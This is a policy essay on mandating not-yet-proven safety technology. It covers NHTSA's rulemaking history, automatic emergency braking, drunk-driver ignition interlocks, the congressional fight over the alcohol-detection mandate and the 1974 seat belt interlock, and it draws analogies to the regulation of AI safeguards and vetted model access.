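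Judges were much more favorable to recalls than to rules, so NHTSA shifted its effort to recalls, and by the mid-1980s it had largely given up writing rules. Mashaw and Harfst call the years from about 1986 to 2002 the "Ice Age of Rulemaking". Congress then passed a series of statutes ordering the agency to resume writing rules, but the new standards, unlike earlier ones, mostly required features that carmakers were already fitting, or planning to fit, to a large share of new cars.

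Mashaw and Harfst compare the costs and safety benefits of NHTSA's rules across these periods and trace individual standards through the rulemaking process. Their cases include electronic stability control (which brakes single wheels to stop a skid), side-impact protection, and measures to keep people from being thrown out of the car. In each case, they find that NHTSA turned industry practice into law. Scholars who count rules across the whole government have disputed the broader idea that American rulemaking has stalled. Those counts are weak evidence against Mashaw and Harfst, whose main claim is about what the rules demand.

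After the change, carmakers had little reason to sue NHTSA over features they were already installing, and courts were unlikely to strike such rules down. The harm from waiting is harder to establish. Mashaw and Harfst think that deferring to the industry's timetable "may well have cost lives", and they give the airbag as an example. NHTSA first proposed automatic crash protection in 1969, but airbags became compulsory in all new cars only with the 1998 model year. The two also suspect that many of the later standards achieved little, since the features would have spread anyway. They do not think recalls made up for this. In some years NHTSA has recalled more vehicles than were sold new, with no demonstrable effect on overall safety.

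Road death rates have fallen sharply since 1966, but NHTSA's own research suggests that much of the fall came from things other than safety technology. Mashaw and Harfst accept that buyers will now pay for some safety features, which nobody expected in 1966. That weakens the general case for forcing technology, but it weakens the case for alcohol detectors less, because few buyers will pay for a device that restrains them.

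NHTSA's record on recent orders from Congress fits their account. By December 2024 it had completed 38 of 57 required rulemakings, according to its *Rulemaking Status Report*. The completed ones included a standard for automatic braking, which most new cars already had in some form. The rules on impairment detection and on an alert for children left in the back seat were unfinished. NHTSA said it had delayed the alert rule because "an effective technology is not yet available".

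### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking should have been an easy case if waiting until a feature is common ends the argument over requiring it. In March 2016, 20 carmakers that together held almost the whole US market promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would make it standard on practically all new cars by September 2022. NHTSA estimated that the pledge would get the feature into cars three years sooner than a formal rule could. This is good evidence for waiting, but the pledge covered modest systems, which only had to slow the car somewhat in track tests at 12 or 25 miles per hour.

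In the 2021 infrastructure law, which also contains the drunk-driving mandate, Congress went further and told the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards for crash avoidance technology, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA could have made the pledge mandatory, but its May 2024 standard required far more. Cars must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour and pass some of the pedestrian tests in the dark. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour for vehicles ahead and up to 45 for pedestrians, according to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

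The Alliance petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, arguing that available technology could not reliably pass the tests and that cars built to pass them would brake earlier than the drivers behind them expected. NHTSA answered that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). It clarified what the warning lights and sounds must do, corrected an error in a test with a partly hidden pedestrian, and rejected the other requests. In January 2025 the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the standard.

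By November 2026 NHTSA, under a new administration, had moved much closer to the industry's position. It proposes giving major carmakers until September 2031 and small ones until September 2032, and it wants a procedure for checking that a car detects a fault in its own braking system and tells the driver. It reasons that carmakers need the time to make the brakes reliable and that drivers have to trust them. It is also asking for comment on whether the standard is practicable at all, and on the danger of cars braking when they should not.

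In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, called the proposed extension "an unnecessary delay". She argued that carmakers had already had more than five years' notice and that 90 per cent of new cars have some form of automatic emergency braking. She also asked NHTSA not to weaken the standard itself, and found it "confounding" that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. One possible answer is that driverless cars usually carry more and costlier sensors than a family saloon.

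Both sides have a reasonable view of the 90 per cent figure. The automatic braking in those cars is mostly the easier version, and the standard requires a harder one that 2025 models have trouble with. But this also makes the advice to wait until a safeguard is proven hard to follow. Carmakers proved automatic braking at low speed, and the dispute moved to high speed and darkness. Unless a regulator says in advance what performance would count as proof, each improvement can restart the argument.

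Industry sometimes objects to safety rules even when the technology is simple and mature, as with seat belt warnings. In early 2025 NHTSA finished a rule that extended these warnings to the rear seats and strengthened those in front. Industry groups asked for a later deadline, and the agency has since eased the burden of complying, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington.

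### What a year of waiting costs

Delay also kills people, and a rough formula shows how many:

lives lost to a delay = years of delay × lives saved per year once every car has the feature

The second term counts the full yearly benefit for each year of delay, even though a new rule saves few lives in its first years, because a delay pushes back the whole rollout, including the years when the benefit is greatest. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the braking standard would save at least 360 lives a year, so a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths. For alcohol detection, Farmer's upper limit of 9,409 lives saved a year implies up to that many additional deaths for each year of delay, spread over the decades it takes to replace the cars on the road. If the detector were half as effective, the figure would be about 4,700.

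The formula leaves out the Alliance's main fear, that a botched early rule could set the whole project back. Suppose waiting delays the safeguard by three years for certain, while acting now risks a backlash that delays it by 15, roughly the length of the Ice Age. Waiting then saves more lives only if the risk of backlash is above one in five. The interlock shows that a backlash can happen. But Mashaw and Harfst blame the Ice Age on many causes, including hostile White House reviews and a committee chairman, Representative John Dingell, who blocked attempts to revive rulemaking. So 15 years is probably too long a delay to attribute to one unpopular device, and if the delay were shorter, the risk would have to be higher than one in five to justify waiting.

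Waiting makes most sense if someone uses the time to learn, and this is the weakest part of the carmakers' case. NHTSA needs to know how a detector performs in real cars before it can write a test, but it reports that no production car has a breath or touch sensor to study. Carmakers have little reason to install one until a rule specifies what it must do. In its comment, the Alliance answers many questions by calling for more research, usually by NHTSA. Some research is under way. Several states are testing DADSS sensors in government vehicles, but drivers must direct a breath at these sensors, so the trials cannot show how a passive sensor would perform with ordinary drivers. Auto Dealer Today reported that the Alliance has also set up a consortium to fund research and consumer education.

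### The driverless-car argument applied to AI

Some opponents of early AI rules cite the debate over driverless cars. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer do so in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have set up a national framework for driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Safety groups, unions, trial lawyers and insurers opposed them, and some warned that the public would become crash test dummies. Both bills failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer do not blame the opponents for all of those deaths, but they say excessive caution fills an "invisible graveyard" with people whom a new technology would have saved.

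They think state legislators are repeating the mistake with more than 1,500 pending AI proposals, many backed by little evidence that they would do more good than harm. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. Their principle is that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance". Governor Gavin Newsom also cited the need for empirical evidence when he vetoed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safeguards for the largest models.

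Driverless cars could have prevented only a small part of the 278,000 deaths by 2024, because companies were still developing them in 2017 and would have needed many years to replace ordinary cars. The argument can also support a mandate. Frazier and Thierer count the deaths that come from holding back an imperfect but useful technology, and supporters of the 2021 mandate do the same for alcohol detectors. The argument counts against an AI safeguard rule only to the extent that the rule delays something beneficial. A law that kept a model off the market until its safeguards were nearly perfect could cause such a delay. A law that required a developer to run the best safety classifier it has would delay much less, although it would still block some legitimate users.

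Requiring real-world results also makes more sense for cars than for AI. Cars crash often enough for researchers to compare driverless ones with human drivers mile for mile, and since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Much of the evidence that driverless cars are safer depends on such data. An AI developer can count the students its classifier turned away, but it will rarely learn which of the people it blocked would have built a weapon. The harms that worry legislators most may also happen only once, in which case waiting for real-world results would mean waiting for an attack. For more frequent harms, people who want evidence before rules have good reason to support mandatory reporting, because otherwise companies would keep the figures to themselves.

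The concern that a mandate will lock in a bad design also applies only partly to AI. A carmaker that has put a faulty sensor into a million dashboards has to recall the cars, while an AI company can replace a classifier on its own servers overnight. An early mistake is therefore easier to correct, as long as the law specifies a result and leaves the method open. If anyone can download the model, however, the developer can't replace the safeguards in copies people already have.

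## The case for starting with high-risk users and incentives

Lawmakers can also require an unfinished device first for the drivers most likely to kill someone, and use safety ratings, government purchases and subsidies to improve it for everyone else. This approach appeals to people who accept that detectors save lives but doubt that sober drivers will tolerate an early version's mistakes. Their main evidence is the alcohol ignition interlock, which American courts have ordered for drunk drivers since the 1980s. *All-Offender Ignition Interlocks* (2026), a fact sheet from the motoring organisation AAA, calls it "a targeted public safety tool, not a blanket punishment". Supporting interlocks does not mean opposing the 2021 mandate, and MADD campaigns for both.

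### How the interlock works

Engineers first tried to test the driver's skill. A prototype called Quick Key measured reaction time, but it produced many false positives because people's reactions vary so much, according to *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011). The first interlock to measure alcohol itself appeared in 1970, but it was unreliable in some conditions and lacked several features needed to prevent cheating.

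According to *Ignition Interlocks* (Mayer, 2019), a toolkit for state officials, early interlocks used semiconductor sensors, which gave frequent false positives because they also react to substances other than alcohol. In the early 1990s manufacturers began moving to fuel cells, which oxidise the alcohol in a breath sample, producing an electric current that grows with the amount of alcohol. Fuel cells respond specifically to alcohol, hold their calibration longer and need less maintenance.

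The interlock keeps the engine from starting if the driver's first breath reads above a set point, usually 0.02. While the car is moving, it requires more breath samples, often every 10 to 15 minutes, so that a sober friend cannot start the car for a drunk driver. Drivers get several minutes to pull over and take the retest. If they fail or ignore it, the horn sounds and the lights flash, but the device never cuts a running engine. This avoids the problem of stopping a moving car, which NHTSA has not solved for the 2021 mandate.

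Manufacturers added most of the protection against cheating on ignition interlocks in the 1990s. Some devices make the driver hum while blowing, which takes practice, so an untrained friend can't easily stand in. Others detect air filtered to remove the alcohol, or reject a breath that is too short. The device logs every test, and the driver usually has to bring the car in every 30 days so a technician can download the log and look for tampering. By May 2019, 22 states required a camera to show who was blowing.

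The official requirements tightened more slowly. NHTSA publishes model specifications for interlocks, which states can adopt or adapt. NHTSA's *Highway safety program; breath alcohol testing devices* records that the version in force until 2013 allowed semiconductor sensors and required a device to be right only 90 per cent of the time on a sample 0.01 above the set point. The revised version (NHTSA, 2013) lists 17 tests, including extreme cold, vibration, cigarette smoke, acetone and tampering. The interlock thus improved while a small group of drivers used it, as the middle position predicts, but mainly in its resistance to cheating. Convicted drivers have to blow into a tube, so interlock makers had little reason to develop the passive sensing that the 2021 mandate requires.

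### From repeat offenders to all offenders

Early programmes depended on individual judges, who placed 10 per cent or less of eligible offenders on interlocks. States then passed laws requiring interlocks for repeat offenders, but other state laws barred the same people from driving at all. Few judges followed the requirement to order a device for a car that the offender could not legally drive.

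Congress used funding to help the laws spread. States risk losing federal highway funds unless they make repeat offenders spend a year either using an interlock or without a licence, according to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine. In 2012 Congress also created grants for states that required interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving, according to *Traffic Safety* (2014), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog. Many states did not qualify, at least five of them because they exempted vehicles owned by an offender's employer.

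*State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) counted the laws in force each year, leaving out California because its rules varied by county. Three states covered all offenders in 2001, and 29 did by 2019. By June 2026, 34 states and Washington, D.C., did, according to MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026). Legislators have extended the laws to more offenders step by step, which makes the interlock a fair precedent for a gradual mandate, although these laws still apply only after an arrest or conviction.

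### Re-arrests with the device and after it

The usual figure for the interlock's effect comes from The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, which summarises the evidence behind a US public health panel's recommendations. Across 13 studies, drivers were re-arrested for drunk driving a median of 67 per cent less often while they had the device than similar offenders without it. Other publications give 64, 70 or 75 per cent, mostly from overlapping evidence. NHTSA's guide for state safety offices attributes the 75 per cent figure to a review of 15 studies, but in Elder and colleagues' review that figure is the median of only nine. The 64 per cent figure comes from a single randomised trial in Maryland.

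That trial is the most informative of the studies, because in most of the others offenders chose the device or a judge chose it for them. Maryland randomly assigned repeat offenders who had won approval to drive again to either an interlock programme or a control group. During the year, 17 of the 698 people in the programme reoffended, against 46 of the 689 in the control group, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks*. Only 64 per cent of the people assigned to the programme installed the device. If the other 36 per cent had reoffended at the control group's rate, about 17 of them would have done so, which is as many as in the whole programme group. The calculation is rough, because those people may have driven less than the control group, but it suggests that the interlock stopped nearly all detected drunk driving in the cars that had it.

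In the other studies, drivers with interlocks tended to be older and richer than those without, which probably made them safer, but they also drove more and had more or worse offences, which probably made them riskier. Elder and colleagues think the bias is small compared with the effect, partly because the trial's result was similar and partly because re-arrests rose to a median of 93 per cent of the comparison group's rate once the interlocks were removed. If the interlock group had been re-arrested less only because its drivers were more careful, its rate should have stayed low.

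The same rebound is the policy's main weakness. Guohua Li, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, told CNN (2017) that the benefit usually lasts only about six months even with the device in place, perhaps because drivers learn to bypass it. Mayer, by contrast, reports that most tampering happens in the first few weeks and that it declines as offenders realise the device records their attempts.

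Longer or more demanding programmes may have a lasting effect. Maryland ran a second randomised trial with two years of interlock use, and the benefit continued after removal, according to Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*. Since 2008, Florida has sent interlock users with four or more violations to 8 to 12 weeks of treatment. Offenders who got both treatment and the interlock reoffended a third less after removal than those who had only the interlock. Some states also keep the device in place until the driver has gone a set period without a failed test. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds ignition interlock compliance-based removal laws help reduce drunk driving* reports that a Governors Highway Safety Association study found this helps reduce repeat offences.

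Interlocks also let offenders drive again. In Quebec, first-time offenders with interlocks had 3.6 times as many crashes of all kinds as those with suspended licences, and repeat offenders had 2.2 times as many, probably because interlock users drove more. In California, interlock users crashed about as often as ordinary drivers.

### Few offenders install one

The device does nothing for the many offenders who never get it. In a 2019 survey of interlock providers, 15 per cent of people arrested for drunk driving had one installed, and 42 per cent of people convicted. The effect on the whole group is roughly:

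fall in re-arrests across the group = share with the device × fall among those who have it

For everyone arrested, that gives 0.15 × 0.67, or about 10 per cent, and only for as long as the devices stay in.

Offenders avoid interlocks by saying they have no car, by waiting out a suspension, or by driving without a licence. Some are never required to install one. When Washington State tightened its rules, installations rose and reoffending fell, but more drivers also had their charges reduced to offences that don't require an interlock, according to IIHS's *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives*. MADD gives 24 states a failing grade for gaps like these.

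Cost discourages people too. In 2006 an interlock cost an average of $175 to install and $2.25 a day to maintain, about $1,000 for the first year, and the offender usually paid.

Far more offenders install interlocks when states leave them fewer alternatives. When California required interlocks in four pilot counties, 42.4 per cent of offenders there installed one, compared with 4.3 per cent elsewhere. In Florida, where offenders subject to the requirement cannot get a licence back without the device, 93 per cent installed it once they qualified. In pilot programmes in Indiana and New Mexico, about two-thirds of offenders accepted the device when the alternative was jail or house arrest.

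### How many lives the laws save

Three national studies have tried to measure whether all-offender laws reduce deaths, and their answers range from 7 to 26 per cent.

Kaufman and Wiebe (2016), in *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths*, used data from 1999 to 2013 for 18 states that adopted such laws and 32 that did not. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

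effect of the law = change in states that adopted it − change over the same years in states that did not

In states with the law, 4.7 people per 100,000 died each year, after adjustment, in crashes involving a driver who had drunk any alcohol, compared with 5.5 in other states. That is about 15 per cent fewer, and the reduction appeared three years after a law took effect. The difference of 0.8 has a wide margin of error, from 0.1 to 1.5. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department service that rates programmes, rates the policy "Promising" based on this study. It also notes that in the 10 states with the fullest alcohol test results, the study found no significant difference in death rates between crashes that involved alcohol and crashes that did not.

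*Ignition Interlock Laws* (McGinty, Tung and colleagues, 2017) compared monthly crash rates before and after each state's interlock law, using data from 1982 onward. Laws covering all offenders were associated with 7 per cent fewer fatal crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level above 0.08, or about 1,250 fewer crashes in total by 2013. Laws covering only some offenders were associated with about 2 per cent fewer. Li called the effects "quite modest".

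Teoh and colleagues tried to account better for other factors that affect road deaths, such as safer cars and the amount of driving. For each state and quarter, they compared the number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes with the number of drivers in fatal crashes where nobody was drunk. The second number should change with traffic and car safety but not with interlock laws.

| Study | Years | What it counted | Fall under all-offender laws |
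|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Wiebe | 1999–2013 | Deaths in crashes where a driver had drunk any alcohol | 15% |
| McGinty and colleagues | 1982–2013 | Fatal crashes with a driver over 0.08 | 7% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 2001–2019 | Drivers at 0.08 or above in fatal crashes | 26% |

Teoh and colleagues also found a 20 per cent fall where the law covered repeat offenders and those with very high readings, and 9 per cent where it covered only repeat offenders. IIHS, which has long promoted interlocks, funded the study and employs two of its authors. The estimate depends heavily on the statistical model, and the raw counts for 2019 do not show the benefit. States with all-offender laws had about 32 drunk drivers in fatal crashes for every 100 drivers in fatal crashes that involved no drunk driver, while the six states with no such requirement had about 29. States with worse drunk driving may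 well pass tougher laws, which the model is meant to correct for.

A rough calculation suggests that 26 per cent is too high for the device alone. Farmer's estimates imply that, of the deaths prevented by blocking every driver at 0.08, only about 9 per cent would come from blocking drivers with a recent drunk-driving conviction. If 42 per cent of these drivers install an interlock and it works two-thirds of the time, deaths fall by 2 or 3 per cent. Any further reduction must come from other drivers taking more care for fear of getting an interlock, or from some other difference between states with these laws and states without them. A study of Nova Scotia's programme found fewer alcohol-related charges and crashes across the whole population, but California's pilot counties did no better than the rest of the state on repeat drunk-driving convictions. The laws probably save lives, but the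 lower estimates are more plausible.

Advocates tend to cite the higher estimates. MADD says states that require interlocks for all offenders see a 26 per cent reduction in drunk-driving deaths, although Teoh and colleagues counted drivers, not deaths, and compared these states with states that had no requirement. AAA (2026) estimates that such laws in the remaining states would save another 716 lives a year. NHTSA's guide gives 2,600, citing Kaufman and Wiebe, but this figure seems to include states that already had the laws, since it is about what 0.8 deaths per 100,000 comes to across the whole US population.

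### Why a false positive is easier to accept here

An interlock can wrongly stop a sober driver, and some users complain that theirs does. The same error rate does less damage among high-risk drivers than it would if every car had an interlock, for two reasons.

People with a drunk-driving conviction are 4.1 times as likely as the average licensed driver to be in a fatal crash while drunk. Because drunk driving is more common in this group, a driver locked out by an interlock is much more likely to have been drinking than an ordinary motorist locked out by the same device. According to MADD, interlocks blocked more than 336,000 attempts to start a car by someone with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or above in 2025.

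A court or licensing agency has also already handled each driver's case. Many of these drivers would otherwise have no licence, so even an interlock that occasionally makes a mistake gives them more freedom. They can usually blow again after a failed test. Mayer reports that most offenders surveyed thought the interlock fair, even if they disliked it, and that families found it reassuring. The low set point also makes the technical job easier, as it does for fleets with a near-zero limit.

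Neither reason applies to a driver who has never been arrested, so a good record among offenders cannot settle whether every car should have a detector. Covering only offenders also leaves most of the danger unaddressed, as Farmer's figures showed.

### Ratings and fleets for everyone else

Supporters of a gradual approach hope that incentives will get the technology into other drivers' cars, as convictions do for offenders. The IIHS plans to count impairment detection towards its top award, TOP SAFETY PICK+, by 2030. NHTSA is considering whether to include information about impairment technology in its New Car Assessment Program, which gives new cars star ratings.

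Awards might get around the weak demand that Zuby described. Buyers who would not pay for a detector may still want a car with a top safety award. If the award requires detection, a carmaker can sell the detector as part of the package. The carmaker also risks less than under a mandate, because it can still sell a car that misses the award.

In *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier proposed copying IIHS for new technologies, including AI. Frazier, who later co-wrote the driverless-car argument against early AI rules, thinks IIHS turned safety from a burden on carmakers into a competitive advantage. In one early case, it put 1970 and 1971 models through the same low-speed crashes and showed that the newer ones cost markedly more to repair, which mattered to buyers because they would pay the bills. An alcohol detector offers buyers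 no such saving, so they have less reason to care about its rating.

Fleets are a better fit because the employer buys the car and somebody else drives it. An employer that would be liable for a drunk employee's crash has a reason to pay for a detector whether or not the employee wants one. Fleets had the smallest lives-saved figure of the groups Farmer considered, so their main value is as a testing ground. Developers are already using data from state trials of DADSS's directed-breath sensors to work towards a passive version.

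### Rewards for safer AI

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes a similar set of incentives for AI. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that the US government has little appetite for mandates and that nobody yet knows which safety measures a mandate should require. Rewards could pay for the research that would make a later mandate sensible. Arbel proposes several:

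- tax credits for safety research, modelled on the 1983 Orphan Drug Act, which rewarded drug companies for work on rare diseases
- a tax credit for customers who use AI systems with a safety certificate, for example 10 per cent of what they spend
- priority in government purchasing and faster security clearances for companies that lead on safety
- a presidential medal and a public leaderboard for safety research

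The credit for customers could also influence foreign developers who sell in the United States, much as American energy-efficiency incentives led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products.

The hard part is certifying that work deserves a safety credit. Arbel admits that scores on many AI safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a company could collect the credit for work that mostly makes its product more powerful. Arbel proposes audits and argues that leading companies already spend so much on capabilities that cheating for a modest subsidy would make no sense. That seems plausible for the largest companies but less so for small ones.

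Some of the evidence for rewards has the same selection problem as the interlock studies. Arbel notes that workplaces in a voluntary programme run by the US workplace safety regulator have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industry averages. But the programme admits workplaces that already meet its standards, so many were probably safer before they joined, and the comparison cannot show how much of the difference the programme caused.

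### Vetted access to AI models

AI companies cannot easily identify high-risk users by their convictions, as interlock programs do. No court has a list of people convicted of trying to build a weapon with a chatbot, and a banned user may return under another name, much as an offender can borrow a car without an interlock. The worst harms may also come from a first offence, before the person has a record.

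Companies can restrict what a model does on dangerous subjects, and then exempt people they have checked. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is less restricted.

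Ordinary drivers need an interlock only if a court orders it, whereas Fable's safeguards apply to ordinary users unless their organisation is approved for Mythos. Vetting should still reduce the damage from false positives, because the people whose legitimate work most resembles misuse have the most reason to apply. A hospital laboratory or a security company can show who it is and what it does, but a student or an independent researcher may find that harder, and would be left with the stricter version and its mistaken refusals. Vetting also depends on the approved organisation controlling its staff and passwords.

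### The least careful maker

Rewards and vetting depend on companies choosing to take part, and Arbel's own example of seat belts illustrates the limit of that approach. In 1956 Ford sold seat belts as a $9 option and gained no competitive edge. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, let other carmakers use the design and, according to Arbel, built a lasting reputation for safety. But federal law did not require seat belts in new American cars until 1968, and until then buyers of other makes depended on what those makers chose to fit.

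The evidence on interlocks supports the same conclusion. California's figures suggest that hardly any offenders install one unless the state requires it, and those who most need one may be the ones who avoid it. An AI developer that cares little about safety can likewise ignore the tax credits and the medal. The 10 per cent customer credit would do nothing about a model that anyone can download free, since there is no price to apply it to, and vetting access to one company's model does not stop someone who can get similar help from another company without any checks.

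Arbel concedes that incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard, and proposes negligence law as the remedy. If the leading companies adopt a safeguard, regulators or courts can treat it as the standard of "reasonable care" and hold slower companies to it. This gives careless developers a reason to catch up even if they never applied for a reward. But a negligence case normally comes after the harm, and it works poorly against developers that are abroad or too small to pay damages, so the proposal leaves room for a narrow mandate on the most dangerous capabilities.

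## The case against devices that can overrule their user

Carmakers object that alcohol detectors do not work well enough yet, but some opponents of the 2021 mandate would object just as much to a detector that never made a mistake. They argue that a car that can stop its owner from driving shifts the decision to drive from the owner to the company that built the car or the government that required the device. They add that such a device must monitor the driver to work, and that it may strand someone in an emergency with nobody to appeal to.

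Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky leads the campaign against the mandate. He told the House in January 2026 that "the car dashboard becomes your judge, your jury and your executioner", according to Military.com's *GOP Lawmakers Want FISA Amendment Amid 'Kill Switch' Car Surveillance Fears* (2026). In an interview reported by Blaze Media, he described a mother who pulls over twice for emergency vehicles, swerves once for a deer and then finds that the car has judged her driving.

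Representative Scott Perry of Pennsylvania objects that the car would overrule the driver without due process. A police officer needs a reason to stop a particular driver, and a court can later review the stop, whereas a built-in detector tests everyone and acts at once. Representative Michael Cloud of Texas therefore says the system "treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect", according to Moran (2026), in *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*. Chip Roy calls the mandate a direct threat to the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, according to McKinnon (2026), in *Roy Pushes FISA Amendment to Kill Biden-Era Car Surveillance Mandate*.

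### Attempts to repeal or defund the mandate

Opponents first tried to defund the mandate, but the House rejected Massie's amendment to do so in November 2023 by 229 votes to 201, according to The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve Kill Switch Mandate* (2023). He tried again on a spending bill on 22 January 2026 and lost 164 to 268, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026). Republican support fell from 199 votes to 160. In the second vote, four Democrats supported Massie, while 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats in opposing him, according to The Dallas Express.

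In April Roy turned to a bill on government surveillance powers, offering a one-sentence amendment to repeal Section 24220. The House took up the bill on 29 April with one amendment already written into the text, according to the Congressional Record (2026), but the section stayed in force. On 18 May Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri filed the same repeal, also one sentence long, as an amendment to a highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act (Burlison, 2026). The committee never acted on it, according to a tracker kept by AMPO (2026), an association of regional transport planning bodies. Perry asked the same committee to remove a planned industry roundtable on impaired-driving technology from the bill, and lost 27 to 37.

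The campaign did better in June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for an amendment by Cloud, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat from Washington State. The amendment would deny NHTSA the money to write the rule and provide instead that the Secretary of Transportation "may study" the technology. The committee then passed the spending bill 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026). The restriction would bind NHTSA only if the final spending law included it. Even then, Section 24220 and its deadlines would remain, but NHTSA would have no money to meet them.

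### What the "kill switch" label gets right

The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile 'Kill Switch' Mandate* (2026) described the mandate as one that "empowers government to remotely disable the vehicles". Representative Keith Self of Texas defended repeal by saying that the government should never be able to kill a car remotely. Section 24220 does not provide for remote shutdown, because the car itself would do both the detecting and the stopping. MADD (2026) says the law also does not authorize satellite tracking, the sale of driver data or police access.

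The label is partly fair. A car that refuses to start because its software classifies the driver as drunk does contain a switch, even though nobody outside the car controls it. How often the switch would be used, and how severe its effects would be, depends on choices NHTSA has not made. A sensor that measured only alcohol would pose no risk to Massie's mother on the hard shoulder, but a system that judged driving performance, which the law also allows, might. The risk would be smaller if the rule required only a warning or a lower speed.

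MADD's list also leaves a gap. Although Section 24220 does not authorise data collection, it does not forbid it or limit what a carmaker may do with a detector's readings. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center raised this in joint comments to NHTSA in March 2024. They did not oppose the mandate, and thought it could provide its safety benefits without any loss of privacy as long as the rule protected the data.

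The groups wanted NHTSA to require systems that store as little data as possible, for as short a time as possible, and that physically cannot send data out of the car. Their model was the better smartphones, which keep a fingerprint in a part of the phone that cannot release it to anyone. They worried about other data as well as alcohol readings. Researchers have used recorded eye movements to help diagnose depression, nerve damage from diabetes and other diseases, so a camera fitted to catch drunk drivers could reveal much else about a driver. According to the groups, carmakers already send location, driving behaviour and video to data brokers, so they also wanted the detector isolated from the car's other computers, even if it would then lose some useful inputs.

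On this view, the strength of the Fourth Amendment objection depends largely on privacy. The groups argued that a sealed detector is just part of how the car operates, but that one that reports to anyone becomes what Roy describes. They also told NHTSA that drivers who do not trust the system will disable it, just as some Tesla owners have hung weights on the steering wheel to fool the car into detecting their hands.

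A detector that keeps its readings inside the car does make errors harder to count. NHTSA would want to know how often production cars stop sober drivers, and the simplest way to find out is to collect every car's readings. The groups answered that measuring accuracy does not justify sending sensitive data out of the car. Without that data, NHTSA would probably have to rely on test fleets whose drivers agreed to share their readings.

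The remote control that people fear comes from the car's network connection, which exists without any mandate. The broadcaster Glenn Beck told Massie he had once heard from the head of OnStar, General Motors' connected-car service, that the company could disable a car. Repealing Section 24220 would not remove that ability. Burlison seems to have seen the wider problem, because he also filed an amendment requiring carmakers to get an owner's consent before taking or selling a car's data. The committee did not act on that amendment either.

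### The seat belt interlock of 1974

Opponents can point to the ignition interlock, which drivers did revolt against. In the early 1970s NHTSA's preferred remedy for low seat belt use was the passive restraint, above all the airbag, which protects people without their doing anything. From January 1972 carmakers had to fit either passive restraints or a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute when someone in front was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review from the US National Academies. Ford pressed the Nixon White House to accept the interlock as an alternative to airbags. When passive restraints fell behind schedule, NHTSA required the interlock as an interim measure. People remember the interlock as government overreach, but it was partly Ford's way of avoiding an airbag requirement.

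Drivers had learned to silence the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them, or by tying a knot in it so that it could not retract. The interlock defeated both tricks by checking the order of events. The engine would start only if the occupant latched the belt, or pulled it out by more than four inches, after sensors in the front seat registered that someone had sat down. A warning also sounded if anyone unbuckled during the trip.

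The interlock rule took effect on 15 August 1973 and covered 1974 models. Carmakers had only about six months' notice, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that NHTSA had funded beforehand, a comparison of rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars with no reminder, on about half in cars with buzzers, and on 56 per cent in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car, and those who had tried the more demanding versions liked them less.

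Some of the trouble came from bad engineering. The weight sensor in the passenger seat could mistake a bag of groceries for an unbelted person and keep the car from starting. Carmakers had fitted a bypass button for malfunctions, but it sometimes failed too. Other annoyances came from the design itself, which required drivers to buckle up even to let the engine idle or move the car a few feet.

Many owners disconnected the device, in some cars by pulling out one plug, and the law let them. Dyson (1974), an NHTSA lawyer, explained in a letter, *FMVSS Interpretation*, that buyers could alter the system or pay a repair shop to do so once they had taken delivery, but a dealer could not disconnect it as part of a sale. He was replying to a query from the head of a St. Louis car-repair association, who had told his representative in Congress that the distinction did not seem logical.

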